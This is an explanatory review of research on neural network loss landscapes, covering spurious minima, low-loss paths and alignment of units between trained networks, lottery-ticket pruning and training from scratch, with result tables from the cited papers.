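*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) studies training sets with almost arbitrary inputs and targets. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for each training example, and each complete on/off pattern defines an activation region of weight space. Inside a region, the network's outputs are linear in the hidden layer's weights. If the gradients of the outputs on the n training examples are linearly independent, the tangent kernel is invertible, which rules out spurious minima inside the region but not at its edges.

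Random patterns of zeros and ones usually make these gradients independent. For n inputs of d numbers each, Karhadkar and colleagues proved that all but a fraction ε of the regions have no spurious minima once the width exceeds both n/d and a term that grows like the logarithm of n/(εd). For 10,000 inputs of 500 numbers each, n/d is 20. This is far below the widths in the kernel proofs, because the argument requires only independent gradients, not a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. However, it does not show how fast training converges.

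The count includes patterns that no weights can produce, and most patterns are impossible in this way when n is much larger than d. When Karhadkar and colleagues counted only the possible regions for inputs that are single numbers, the required width rose to the order of n·log(n/ε). A region without spurious minima doesn't necessarily contain an exact solution, but they showed that for single-number inputs most regions do if the network is wide enough.

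These results assume that training minimizes the error alone, but developers usually add weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues proved in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025) that, with weight decay, nearly all regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minima if the network is wide enough. For n training examples with d inputs each, the required width is on the order of the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ, times a logarithmic factor. With 20 examples, 2ⁿ is about a million.

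Without the penalty, any exact fit is a global minimum, but with it, only the few settings that best balance small error and small weights are. A region contains one of these only if its units happen to have the right on-off patterns. The huge width is needed in at least some cases. For inputs at right angles to each other and a modest penalty, Boursier and colleagues showed that the share of regions with a global minimum is at most the width divided by 2 to the power n\*, where n\* is the number of positive or negative targets, whichever is larger. With 50 of each and a million hidden units, that share is less than one in a billion. Gradient descent with very small steps then almost certainly misses the global minimum, whatever the scale of the random starting weights.

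Weight decay makes the best solution much harder to find, but it doesn't necessarily make the data harder to fit. In another example, Boursier and colleagues proved that a network of any width, if it starts with small weights, can end close to an exact fit while behaving like a single unit. It computes a simple function, although its squared weights add up to more than necessary.

### Bad minima and bad basins

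Sun explains that if the last hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, then under mild conditions the loss has no bad basins, which are regions where the loss must rise along every path before it can reach a lower value. The loss can still have spurious minima, which can lie in flat regions that lead to a lower loss further away.

ReLU networks of any width have an obvious bad local minimum. If every hidden unit is off for every training example, the output is zero and small changes to the weights have no effect. One path leads out without ever increasing the loss. It sets a unit's output weight to zero, turns the unit on for some example with a nonzero target, and then adjusts the output weight to reduce the error. Gradient descent doesn't take this path because the gradient is zero where it starts.

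Extra width makes this trap unlikely but doesn't remove it. In a network with 100 hidden units, if each unit's starting weights are equally likely to leave it on or off for a given example, independently of the other units, the chance that all 100 are off is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Spurious minima also occur with smooth activations. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, shows this for sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For any three or more distinct single-number inputs, and any width, there are targets for which the loss has a spurious minimum. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) extends such constructions to most common activations, with generic inputs when the number of examples is large compared with the square of the input dimension. For sigmoid units, the targets that produce spurious minima fill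 a set of positive volume rather than being isolated exceptions.

The evidence suggests that extra width often turns bad minima into saddles or makes training less likely to end in a bad minimum, but it doesn't justify claiming that wide networks have none.

### Training a small network from scratch

A student network with as many units as its teacher (K = M) has exactly enough to represent it, but with 17 units each, only 13 percent of runs found the solution, even with unlimited data and exact gradients.

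Training a larger student and then shrinking it avoids much of the difficulty. Safran and colleagues proved that in any exact solution, each student unit is a multiple (possibly zero) of one teacher unit, and the multiples for each teacher unit add up to 1. A student with 19 units that has reached zero loss can therefore be reduced to 17 by adding weight vectors that point in the same direction, without changing its output on any input. Deleting a unit instead of merging it preserves the output only if the unit's weights are zero.

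Repeated runs would also work at this size. With a 13 percent chance of success per run, 20 independent runs would find the solution about 94 percent of the time. But the chance per run falls as M grows, and training a large network even once takes a lot of compute.

These results concern networks with one hidden layer and artificial data, so they offer only a possible reason why pruned networks often do worse when trained from new random weights. But they show that a small network's failure to learn a behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour needs a larger network, since the small network may produce it with weights that training did not find.

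## Experiments on low-loss paths between trained networks

Overparameterized networks have many weight settings with zero loss, and training runs that start from different random weights usually end at different ones. To find out how these settings are related, researchers measure the loss along paths through weight space from one trained network to another. If the loss stays low along a path, both networks lie in one connected low-loss region, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

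The simplest route is a straight line. For networks with weights A and B, the points on it are (1 − t)A + tB, with t running from 0 to 1. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use the standard definition of the barrier:

barrier = maximum over t of { L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)] }

L is the loss, and the term in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from one network to the other. Two networks with similar losses and a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a trained solution.

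A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU units, whose output is the sum of the two units' signals. Network A has input weights (1, −1), so its first unit responds to positive inputs, its second responds to negative ones, and the output is the absolute value of x. Network B has input weights (−1, 1), which swaps the units' roles but leaves the output unchanged. Halfway between A and B, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, each with target 1, the loss is zero at A and B and ½ at the midpoint, so the barrier is ½.

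### Curved paths

In 2018, two groups found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*; Draxler and colleagues, *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*). One way to find such a path between trained networks A and B is to join each to a third network, C, with a straight line, then train only C to lower the loss at random points on both lines. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found that these paths belong to multi-dimensional low-loss regions that join many trained networks (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, 2021).

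Spare units help to explain why such paths exist. In the two-unit network above, every path, straight or curved, crosses a barrier. The first unit's input weight has to change from 1 to −1, so at some point it is zero. At that point only the second unit can respond, and to at most one of the two training inputs. The output for the other input is 0 instead of 1, so the loss is at least ¼.

If we add a third unit with an output weight of zero, its input weight can change to 1 without affecting the network's output. Its output weight can then rise from 0 to 1 while the first unit's falls from 1 to 0. The first unit now has no effect on the output, so its input weight can change from 1 to −1, and it can replace the second unit in the same way. The second unit's input weight can then change to 1, and the second unit can replace the third. These steps take the network from A to B while its output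 remains the absolute value of x.

*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) credits Nguyen with a general proof that, under mild assumptions, for any given loss level, all the settings with lower loss form one connected set. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues use the spare-unit idea to prove a more specific result for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They move each solution, without raising the loss, until it uses at most half of the units. They then place two solutions on different units and shift gradually from one to the other. For one of the optimizers they study, the proof needs a width of 4P, where P is the number of on/off patterns a unit can have on the training inputs. P can grow as fast as the number of examples raised to the power of the input dimension, so this theorem, like many of the convergence proofs, requires widths far beyond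 those in use.

### Reordering hidden units

Swapping the two units of network B turns it into network A, which removes the barrier without the need for a curved path. Every hidden layer has this permutation symmetry, meaning its units can be reordered, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. A layer of only ten units has about 3.6 million orderings, and nothing makes two training runs end in the same one.

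Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in the order of neurons account for the barriers between trained networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) restates the conjecture as a claim that if networks are wide enough, training very probably ends in a set of solutions where a suitable reordering removes the barrier between any two. The paper distinguishes this from stronger claims, such as that each network has a single ordering that removes its barriers with all the others. Pairwise success does not establish that claim, because a reordering that works for one pair of networks need not work for another.

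Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested the idea in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) with three methods for matching units. Weight matching pairs units whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar, so it needs no data. If the order of units in the neighbouring layers is fixed, finding the best pairing for one layer is a standard assignment problem that can be solved quickly. But reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly. Of the other two methods, one matches units by their activations on data, and the other uses gradients of the loss to improve the pairing.

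These methods took seconds to minutes and joined large ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with no loss barrier, but they failed on thin networks. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that general linear maps relate the internal signals of two trained networks, and that these maps become simple reorderings only as width goes to infinity. If so, matching units one to one is least reliable for narrow networks, including those that structured pruning produces.

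To merge several networks, *Git Re-Basin* reorders the neurons in each one to match the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may have a high loss. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

### Wider symmetries in transformers

Transformers allow many other weight changes that preserve the function. Each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The weights can be rewritten so that the only nonlinear operation on the stream itself is a rescaling of its length, which treats all directions alike. Rotating everything the layers write to the stream and undoing the rotation wherever they read from it therefore leaves every output unchanged. Some pairs of weight matrices in attention heads affect the output only through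 their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the inverse also preserves the function.

Theus and colleagues use these symmetries in a method called learned matching. They start from weight matching, then mix the two networks in random proportions between 40:60 and 60:40 and measure the mixture's loss on training data. They use the gradient of that loss to adjust the reorderings and rotations, which leaves the functions that the two networks compute unchanged.

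The tests used small Vision Transformers (transformers for images) and small versions of GPT-2, a language model. For Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 with weight matching and 0.00 with learned matching. For GPT-2, the corresponding barriers were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a barrier of 0.41 still means a perplexity about 50 percent higher than expected from the endpoints.

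The method also works for networks of different widths, since a narrow network can be rewritten as a wide one that computes the same function. Theus and colleagues used it to connect Vision Transformers with internal vectors of 256 and 512 numbers. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller network, and they found zero-barrier paths only by adjusting the mixing proportions toward the larger one.

Learned matching partly optimizes the quantity it reports. A rotation of a 512-dimensional stream has 130,816 free parameters, and the method chooses them to lower the loss of the mixture. The resulting low barrier is real and shows that some alignment works on this loss, but it is weaker evidence about other data.

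### Pretrained models with billions of parameters

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended learned matching to publicly available language models. Most of the model pairs come from the Pythia family, with one model trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two 1.8-billion-parameter models were trained on different collections. The table shows the barriers on Wikipedia text.

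| Pair of models | Without alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Scale alone does not remove barriers. The two OLMo models have perplexities of about 11 and 12, but halfway between them perplexity is 52. Two large Vision Transformers classify 86 and 83 percent of images correctly, but accuracy falls to 69 percent at the worst point on the aligned path between them.

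Li and Shen's method transforms both networks, whereas Theus and colleagues transformed only one. Li and Shen prove that any alignment reached by transforming both networks can also be reached by transforming one. Transforming both still lowered the barrier for the 160-million-parameter models from 0.27 to 0.18. They attribute this gain to overparameterization, since the redundant parameters make the search for a good alignment easier.

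The Pythia figures also understate how much the loss varies along the path. For the largest pair, perplexity starts at 13.2, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, rises to 15.7 in the middle, falls again to 9.8 and ends at 13.0. The barrier is 0.18 because it measures the rise in loss from the two ends to the peak. The rise from the two low points is about 0.48. Mixtures near the ends probably do better than the original models because the alignment was optimized on text from the same source as the test.

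On other tasks, the mixtures do much worse than the original networks. The billion-parameter Pythia model answers 83.9 percent of questions correctly on SciQ, a science test, but the aligned mixture gets only 64.4 percent. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, accuracy falls from 71.0 to 56.4 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. These losses would have been hard to predict from the barrier of 0.23 on Wikipedia text.

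### Optimizer choice and the roles of units

Zhang and colleagues compared two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales the step for each weight separately, while the newer Muon works on whole weight matrices. When they converge, AdamW's solutions satisfy a limit on the size of the largest weight, and Muon's solutions satisfy a limit on how much a weight matrix can stretch any input.

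In a network with two hidden units, these preferences can lead to solutions that no zero-loss path connects. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset from several pairs of opposite inputs, like 1 and −1 in the example above. Each unit has to cover one input from every pair, and the inputs can be divided between the units in several ways. AdamW and Muon favour different divisions, so swapping the units does not make the solutions match. Every path between them reaches a summed loss of at least ½.

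In GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters, loss barriers between runs with the same optimizer ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 across five datasets, measured along straight lines between aligned networks. Adding one bend to each path reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

A bent path also joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along the path, but the models' internal structure changed substantially. The stable rank of a weight matrix, which measures how evenly the matrix acts in different directions, rose from 61 to 140. On text from a different source than the training data, intermediate models did better than the endpoints would suggest, so a property that the loss doesn't measure can also improve along a path.

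Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) ask in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* when separate training runs give the same unit the same role, which would make reordering unnecessary. One way to encourage this is to give each unit a different set of weights that training cannot change. A pruning mask is a special case in which these weights are all zero.

They prove that such a mask often has less effect than it seems to. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, a unit that does not receive one input can often recover the same information from others. In the earlier two-weight example, either input can replace the other on the training data. Sharing a mask therefore does not ensure that two pruned networks use corresponding units for the same purpose. Large fixed random weights are more effective, but Bürgin and colleagues show that these weights also restrict which features the network can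 learn.

### Networks that rely on different cues

A low-loss path constrains behaviour only on the data used to compute the loss, and anything the loss does not measure can change along the path. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested this by building networks that solve the same task in different ways.

Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that depended on the correct label. A network can then classify a picture by the object or by the box, and networks tend to learn the box because it is easier. They trained some networks on images with boxes and others on images without them. They then tested each network on images with the box removed, with the box moved at random, and with the box kept in place but the picture replaced. They say two networks have similar mechanisms if they are unaffected by the same changes.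 This definition concerns which features of the input matter, and does not require the two networks to perform the same internal computation.

Curved low-loss paths connected networks that relied on the box to networks that ignored it. Loss did not stay low along straight paths between them, even after the neurons were reordered. Along each of these paths, performance dropped on at least some of the altered images, so the networks on the path did not all solve the task in the same way.

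Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, then their mechanisms differ. They acknowledge that the converse is false, so networks with different mechanisms can still be joined by such a path. For example, in a linear model, such as the earlier one with two weights, a straight low-loss path joins any two exact solutions, even if they use different inputs.

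The conjecture has a practical consequence for fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on data where 60 percent of the images had a box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, a fine-tuned network generally stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. They also designed a fine-tuning method that creates a loss barrier between the new network and the original and makes the internal signals for images with and without boxes more similar. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

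| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the correct label | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4 | 8.75 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on images without boxes. The other rows show that ordinary fine-tuning left the reliance on the box largely intact. In the last row, high accuracy means the network follows the box and ignores the picture, and chance is 10 percent.

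The alternative worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90 percent of the original training images had a cue, the network still followed the cue on 46 percent of images whose picture had been replaced. The method needs both of its added terms because networks separated by a barrier can differ in many ways, and the barrier alone does not ensure that they differ in the desired way.

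### Fine-tuned language classifiers

The cues in these experiments were artificial, but *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern without planted cues. The study examined 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer.

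A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. The diagnostic dataset HANS exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", where the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the barriers between them, measured on MNLI alone. Because the loss can fall and then rise along a path, they used the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between two models, which they call the convexity gap. The models formed two clusters, one of 88 and one of 12. Average accuracy on MNLI was 84.4 percent for the larger cluster and 83.9 percent for the smaller. On the word-overlap part of HANS, it was 30.1 percent for the larger cluster and 9.6 percent for the smaller. Models in both clusters often relied on the shortcut, but those in the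 smaller cluster did so much more consistently.

They also found curved paths between the clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant but the HANS loss peaked partway. The intermediate models relied on the shortcut more than the endpoint with the lower HANS loss did, but testing on MNLI would have shown little sign of this.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On a dataset of paraphrased questions, the clusters scored 0.436 and 0.424 on the diagnostic test and differed more clearly in ordinary test performance. On a grammar task, one of the 48 models accounted for all the large barriers. RoBERTa models, which share BERT's architecture but were pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size on MNLI but formed no clear clusters. The distance between two models in weight space also predicted their behaviour well, so the barrier may not be the underlying cause.

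### What a barrier is evidence of

Later work on transformer symmetries makes it harder to infer from a barrier that two networks use different mechanisms. The conjecture of Lubana and colleagues applies only after accounting for every relevant symmetry. Aligning the GPT-2 pairs lowered the barrier from 4.35 to 0.41 without changing either network's function, so most of the original barrier did not reflect a difference in what the networks had learned. The remaining 0.41 could reflect a real difference or an imperfect search for the best alignment. Juneja and colleagues checked reorderings within attention heads and found that none were needed, but they did not try the wider symmetries. Their models started from the same pretrained weights, so they are less likely to be misaligned than separately trained networks.

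A loss barrier between models with a common origin is a reason to look for differences in their behaviour, and researchers can measure it without guessing what those differences might be. A low barrier is much weaker evidence that the models are similar, because they can still rely on different cues, differ in weight structure and have large losses on other tasks. Researchers also use barriers to check whether winning tickets are stable to training noise.

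Along the straight line in weight space from a dense network to its pruned, unretrained copy, the removed weights shrink gradually to zero. Even if loss on ordinary text stays low along the whole line, the copy's safety still needs to be tested directly.

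## Lottery ticket experiments: small networks that train as well as large ones

Pruned networks had usually trained poorly from scratch, but Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis proposed that some could train as well as the dense network. It holds that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, initialized so that "it can match the test accuracy of the original network" after at most as many training steps. Frankle and Carbin call this subnetwork a winning ticket because it happened to draw starting weights that suit learning.

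### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin look for winning tickets with a procedure known as iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give a dense network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20 percent of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

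Each round keeps 80 percent of the remaining weights, so a share of 0.8ⁿ is left after n rounds. That is 51 percent after three rounds, 21 percent after seven, 11 percent after ten and 3.5 percent after fifteen. For LeNet, the digit classifier with 266,000 weights, fifteen rounds leave roughly 9,400. Finding and training this small network takes sixteen training runs, fifteen of them on larger networks, so the procedure is a way to study training but doesn't reduce the computation it requires.

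Frankle and Carbin applied this procedure to LeNet and to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how soon each pruned network reached its lowest validation loss (loss on held-out data) and its accuracy at that point. The table shows the best results and, in brackets, the share of weights remaining.

| Network | Weights | Speed compared with the dense network | Gain in test accuracy |
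|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | 1.6 times (21%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

Moderate pruning improved these networks, but heavier pruning eventually undid the gain. LeNet had fallen back to the dense network's training speed and accuracy when 3.6 percent of its weights remained. The three convolutional networks stayed above their original accuracy until about 2 percent of their weights remained.

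As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. With 21 percent of its weights remaining, LeNet took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss as it did with the original starting weights, and it was half a percentage point less accurate. Its accuracy began to fall below the dense network's at that size, while the ticket with its original starting weights matched the dense network until about 3 percent remained. On this easy task, the original starting weights sped up learning and improved accuracy on new images, but the pruned network fitted the training images perfectly even with new starting weights.

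The mask also matters by itself. At moderate sparsity, pruned Conv-2 and Conv-4 networks trained from new random weights were at least as accurate as the dense networks.

### Why larger networks needed a later starting point

In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets only if they kept the learning rate low or raised it gradually at the start of training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with standard settings and larger networks. The last two networks in the table classify photographs from ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

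| Network | Dense | Ticket | Ticket's mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Only LeNet has a winning ticket. In the other networks, the original starting weights give almost no advantage over new ones. Lowering the learning rate tenfold does produce a winning ticket in ResNet-20, but it also reduces the dense network's accuracy from 91.7 to 88.8 percent, so the ticket has a lower accuracy to match.

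To explain the failures, Frankle and colleagues developed a test called instability analysis. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so two runs from identical weights still differ. They train two copies of a network from the same state, with the examples in different random orders, and measure the error barrier, which is the largest rise in error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the rise is less than 2 percentage points, the network is stable, meaning that the random order no longer affects which low-error region training ends in.

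LeNet was the only dense network that was stable from its first step. The others became stable partway through training, ResNet-20 after 3 percent of its steps and ResNet-50 after 20 percent. The pruned networks showed the same pattern, and the ones unstable at initialization were also the ones that failed to match the dense network.

Frankle and colleagues therefore changed step 4 to rewind the surviving weights to a point early in the dense network's training. Rewinding to 0.8 percent of the way through training was enough to make the pruned ResNet-20 stable with 17 percent of its weights left, and 5.5 percent was enough for ResNet-50. The pruned networks began to match the dense networks at nearly the same points. Rewinding did not help networks with random masks.

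Stability and accuracy appeared together, but this does not show that one causes the other. In less heavily pruned versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16, they did not always appear at the same rewinding point.

The result helps explain why small networks are hard to train, which the number of weights does not. Pruned to 1.5 percent of its weights, VGG-16 still has about 220,000 for 50,000 training images, yet its training error reached zero only with rewinding. Training the full network briefly gave the surviving weights a starting point from which the small network could finish training on its own, which random initialization had not done in these cases.

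Frankle and colleagues no longer call such networks winning tickets, because their starting weights are not random. Many later papers use the name anyway. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes rewinding weights to their values from about 1 percent of the way through training as common.

### The dispute over training from scratch

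*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) challenged the idea that a pruned network needs the weights it inherits from the dense one. The researchers used several structured pruning methods, which remove whole channels or layers, and trained the resulting small architectures from new random weights instead of fine-tuning the surviving ones. In one ImageNet experiment, a ResNet-34 had 73.3 percent accuracy before pruning and 72.6 percent after pruning and fine-tuning. Training the pruned architecture from scratch gave 72.8 percent with the same number of passes through the data as the dense network, and 73.0 percent with a longer run that compensated for the small network using less compute per step.

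"Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning" suggests that automatic pruning methods are often useful because they find a good architecture. On one VGG network, a method that chose how many channels to keep in each layer matched the accuracy of uniform pruning with a fifth as many parameters. On ResNets and DenseNets, where the method removed about the same share of channels from each layer, it had little or no advantage.

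Pruning individual weights gave a different result on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with 60 percent of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1 percent accuracy after fine-tuning but at most 74.9 percent when trained from scratch.

Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested winning tickets directly, and found that the learning rate explained why their results conflicted with Frankle and Carbin's. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with 80 percent of their weights pruned in a single round.

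| Network and initial learning rate | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
| ResNet-50, 0.01 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| ResNet-50, 0.1 | 91.83 | 91.69 |

The original weights help only at the lower learning rate, and new random weights trained at the higher rate do better than the ticket trained at the lower one. Frankle and colleagues accept that tickets fail in such settings when the weights are reset to initialization, so they instead rewind the weights to their values from shortly after training begins.

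The comparison with fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. According to *Dynamical Isometry* (2021), Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned with a poor learning-rate schedule, and fine-tuning the pruned ResNet-34 with a better one beats training the same architecture from scratch. However, the better schedules ran for 90 passes through the data, compared with 20 in the original fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

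Inherited weights can therefore help, but the advantage is often a percentage point or less and depends on how carefully each network's training is tuned. A network that inherits only an architecture can score about as well as one that also inherits weights, so equal accuracy is again little evidence of a shared mechanism.

### What a mask carries

Step 3 chooses the mask at the end of training, but step 4 applies it to weights from the beginning. The mask must therefore carry some information from the end of training back to the start. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied what this information is by comparing the trained networks from successive rounds.

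Trained networks from successive pruning rounds are linearly connected until the sparsity at which accuracy starts to drop. Paul and colleagues conclude that a good mask identifies a smaller set of weights that can still reach the low-error region the previous network occupied. Training returns to that region because it tolerates large disturbances. When the researchers moved the rewound weights in a random direction by the same distance that pruning moves them, training still ended in the same region.

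They also explain why 20 percent at a time works better than removing everything at once. Let R be the distance that pruning moves the trained weights. For each direction in weight space, let r be the distance the weights can move before the error rises above an accepted limit, so that r is large in flat directions. Treating the error surface as a simple bowl and the mask as a random choice, their formula amounts to

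largest share that one round can remove ≈ average of r² / (R² + r²) over all directions

A flat direction with r = 3R contributes 0.9 to the average, and a steep one with r = R/3 contributes 0.1. If half of the directions are flat and half are steep, a round can remove about half of the weights. A larger cut increases R, which lowers the limit. The surface around the solution also becomes steeper as the network gets sparser, so a cut that was safe in the first round may fail in the tenth.

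The formula was good at predicting when random pruning would fail. Removing the smallest weights did slightly better than predicted, because these weights tend to lie along flat directions. Retraining between rounds of pruning is necessary because it produces new small weights. Ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate leaves too few of them, so the next round damages the network more.

The mask partly reflects the training data. Redman and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every hidden unit starts with a connection to every pixel, on small ImageNet pictures. They pruned the networks in ten rounds, each removing 30 percent of the remaining weights, until 2.8 percent were left. Many of the surviving connections to a unit came from one small patch of the image. Such local connections suit images, and engineers build them into convolutional networks by hand. The patches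 did not appear when they used artificial images with the same average brightness and the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges, so the mask's local structure came from something the dense network had learned about edges.

The signs of the weights also matter. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) reported that a ticket trains well from new random values as long as each weight keeps its original sign. Later experiments in larger networks did not confirm this. In *Find a Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) attribute the failure to normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. The scaling factors in these layers start at 1 and almost always stay positive, so only their sizes contain useful information.

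Oh and colleagues trained the network to tolerate losing those sizes by running it, at each step, with a random mixture of its current and initial normalization values. They then applied the pruned network's mask and signs to new random weights and trained the result to an accuracy close to the dense network's. If this holds generally, a ticket does not depend on one lucky set of starting values. But finding the mask and signs still required repeatedly training larger networks, and the two can hold a lot of information from that training. A mask that keeps 100,000 of a million weights can hold up to about 469,000 bits, and the signs can hold another 100,000.

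### Wider networks do not hide the same small core

If a wide trained network consisted of a small working core plus spare weights, making the network wider would add spare weights and leave the core the same size. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* by training networks of different widths and then removing the smallest weights, without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5 percent.

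| Width of LeNet | Weights | Share kept | Share expected if the core stayed the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Double | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| Five times | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% |

The core grew from about 115,000 weights to about 620,000. Even after pruning, the widest network was larger than the unpruned double-width network. In ResNets, the share of weights kept stayed between 53 and 55 percent over a twentyfold range of widths. In the fully connected networks, it fell from 70.6 percent at a tenth of the standard width to 32.2 percent at five times the standard width. This was a much slower fall than if the core had stayed the same size.

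More recent results for transformers also do not clearly show that pruning damages larger models less, though the models differ in total size and not only in width. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) reports pruning to 60 percent sparsity in the Qwen3 family of text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Scores on a standard benchmark fell by 18.0 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 19.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

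Results differ when networks are retrained after pruning. Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, found that the error of iteratively pruned networks follows a simple formula in which changes in width, depth and the share of weights kept can offset each other. A wide network pruned heavily can have the same error as a narrower one pruned lightly. So a small network that does the task may exist even though the wide network, as trained, uses many more weights. Removing small weights is a crude way to measure how many a network uses, and a better method might find a smaller core, but these experiments give no reason to expect a core of fixed size.

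### Good subnetworks without any training

Zhou and colleagues also found masks that let a network with random, untrained weights correctly classify 86 percent of handwritten digits and 41 percent of CIFAR-10 images. Guessing would give about 10 percent on either task.

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the stronger claim that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs about as well as a trained network, without any change to its weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the first proof to Malach and colleagues in 2020. That proof requires a random network far larger than the target network it imitates. In the same year, Pensia and colleagues reduced the extra width to a logarithmic factor, using a random network twice as deep as the target.

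The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. A subset of n random paths, each passing through an extra hidden unit, imitates one weight w of the target network. A path that carries a positive signal multiplies it by the product of the path's two random weights. (Other paths handle negative signals in the same way.) The products of the paths kept after pruning add up, so the task is to find a subset whose sum is close to w.

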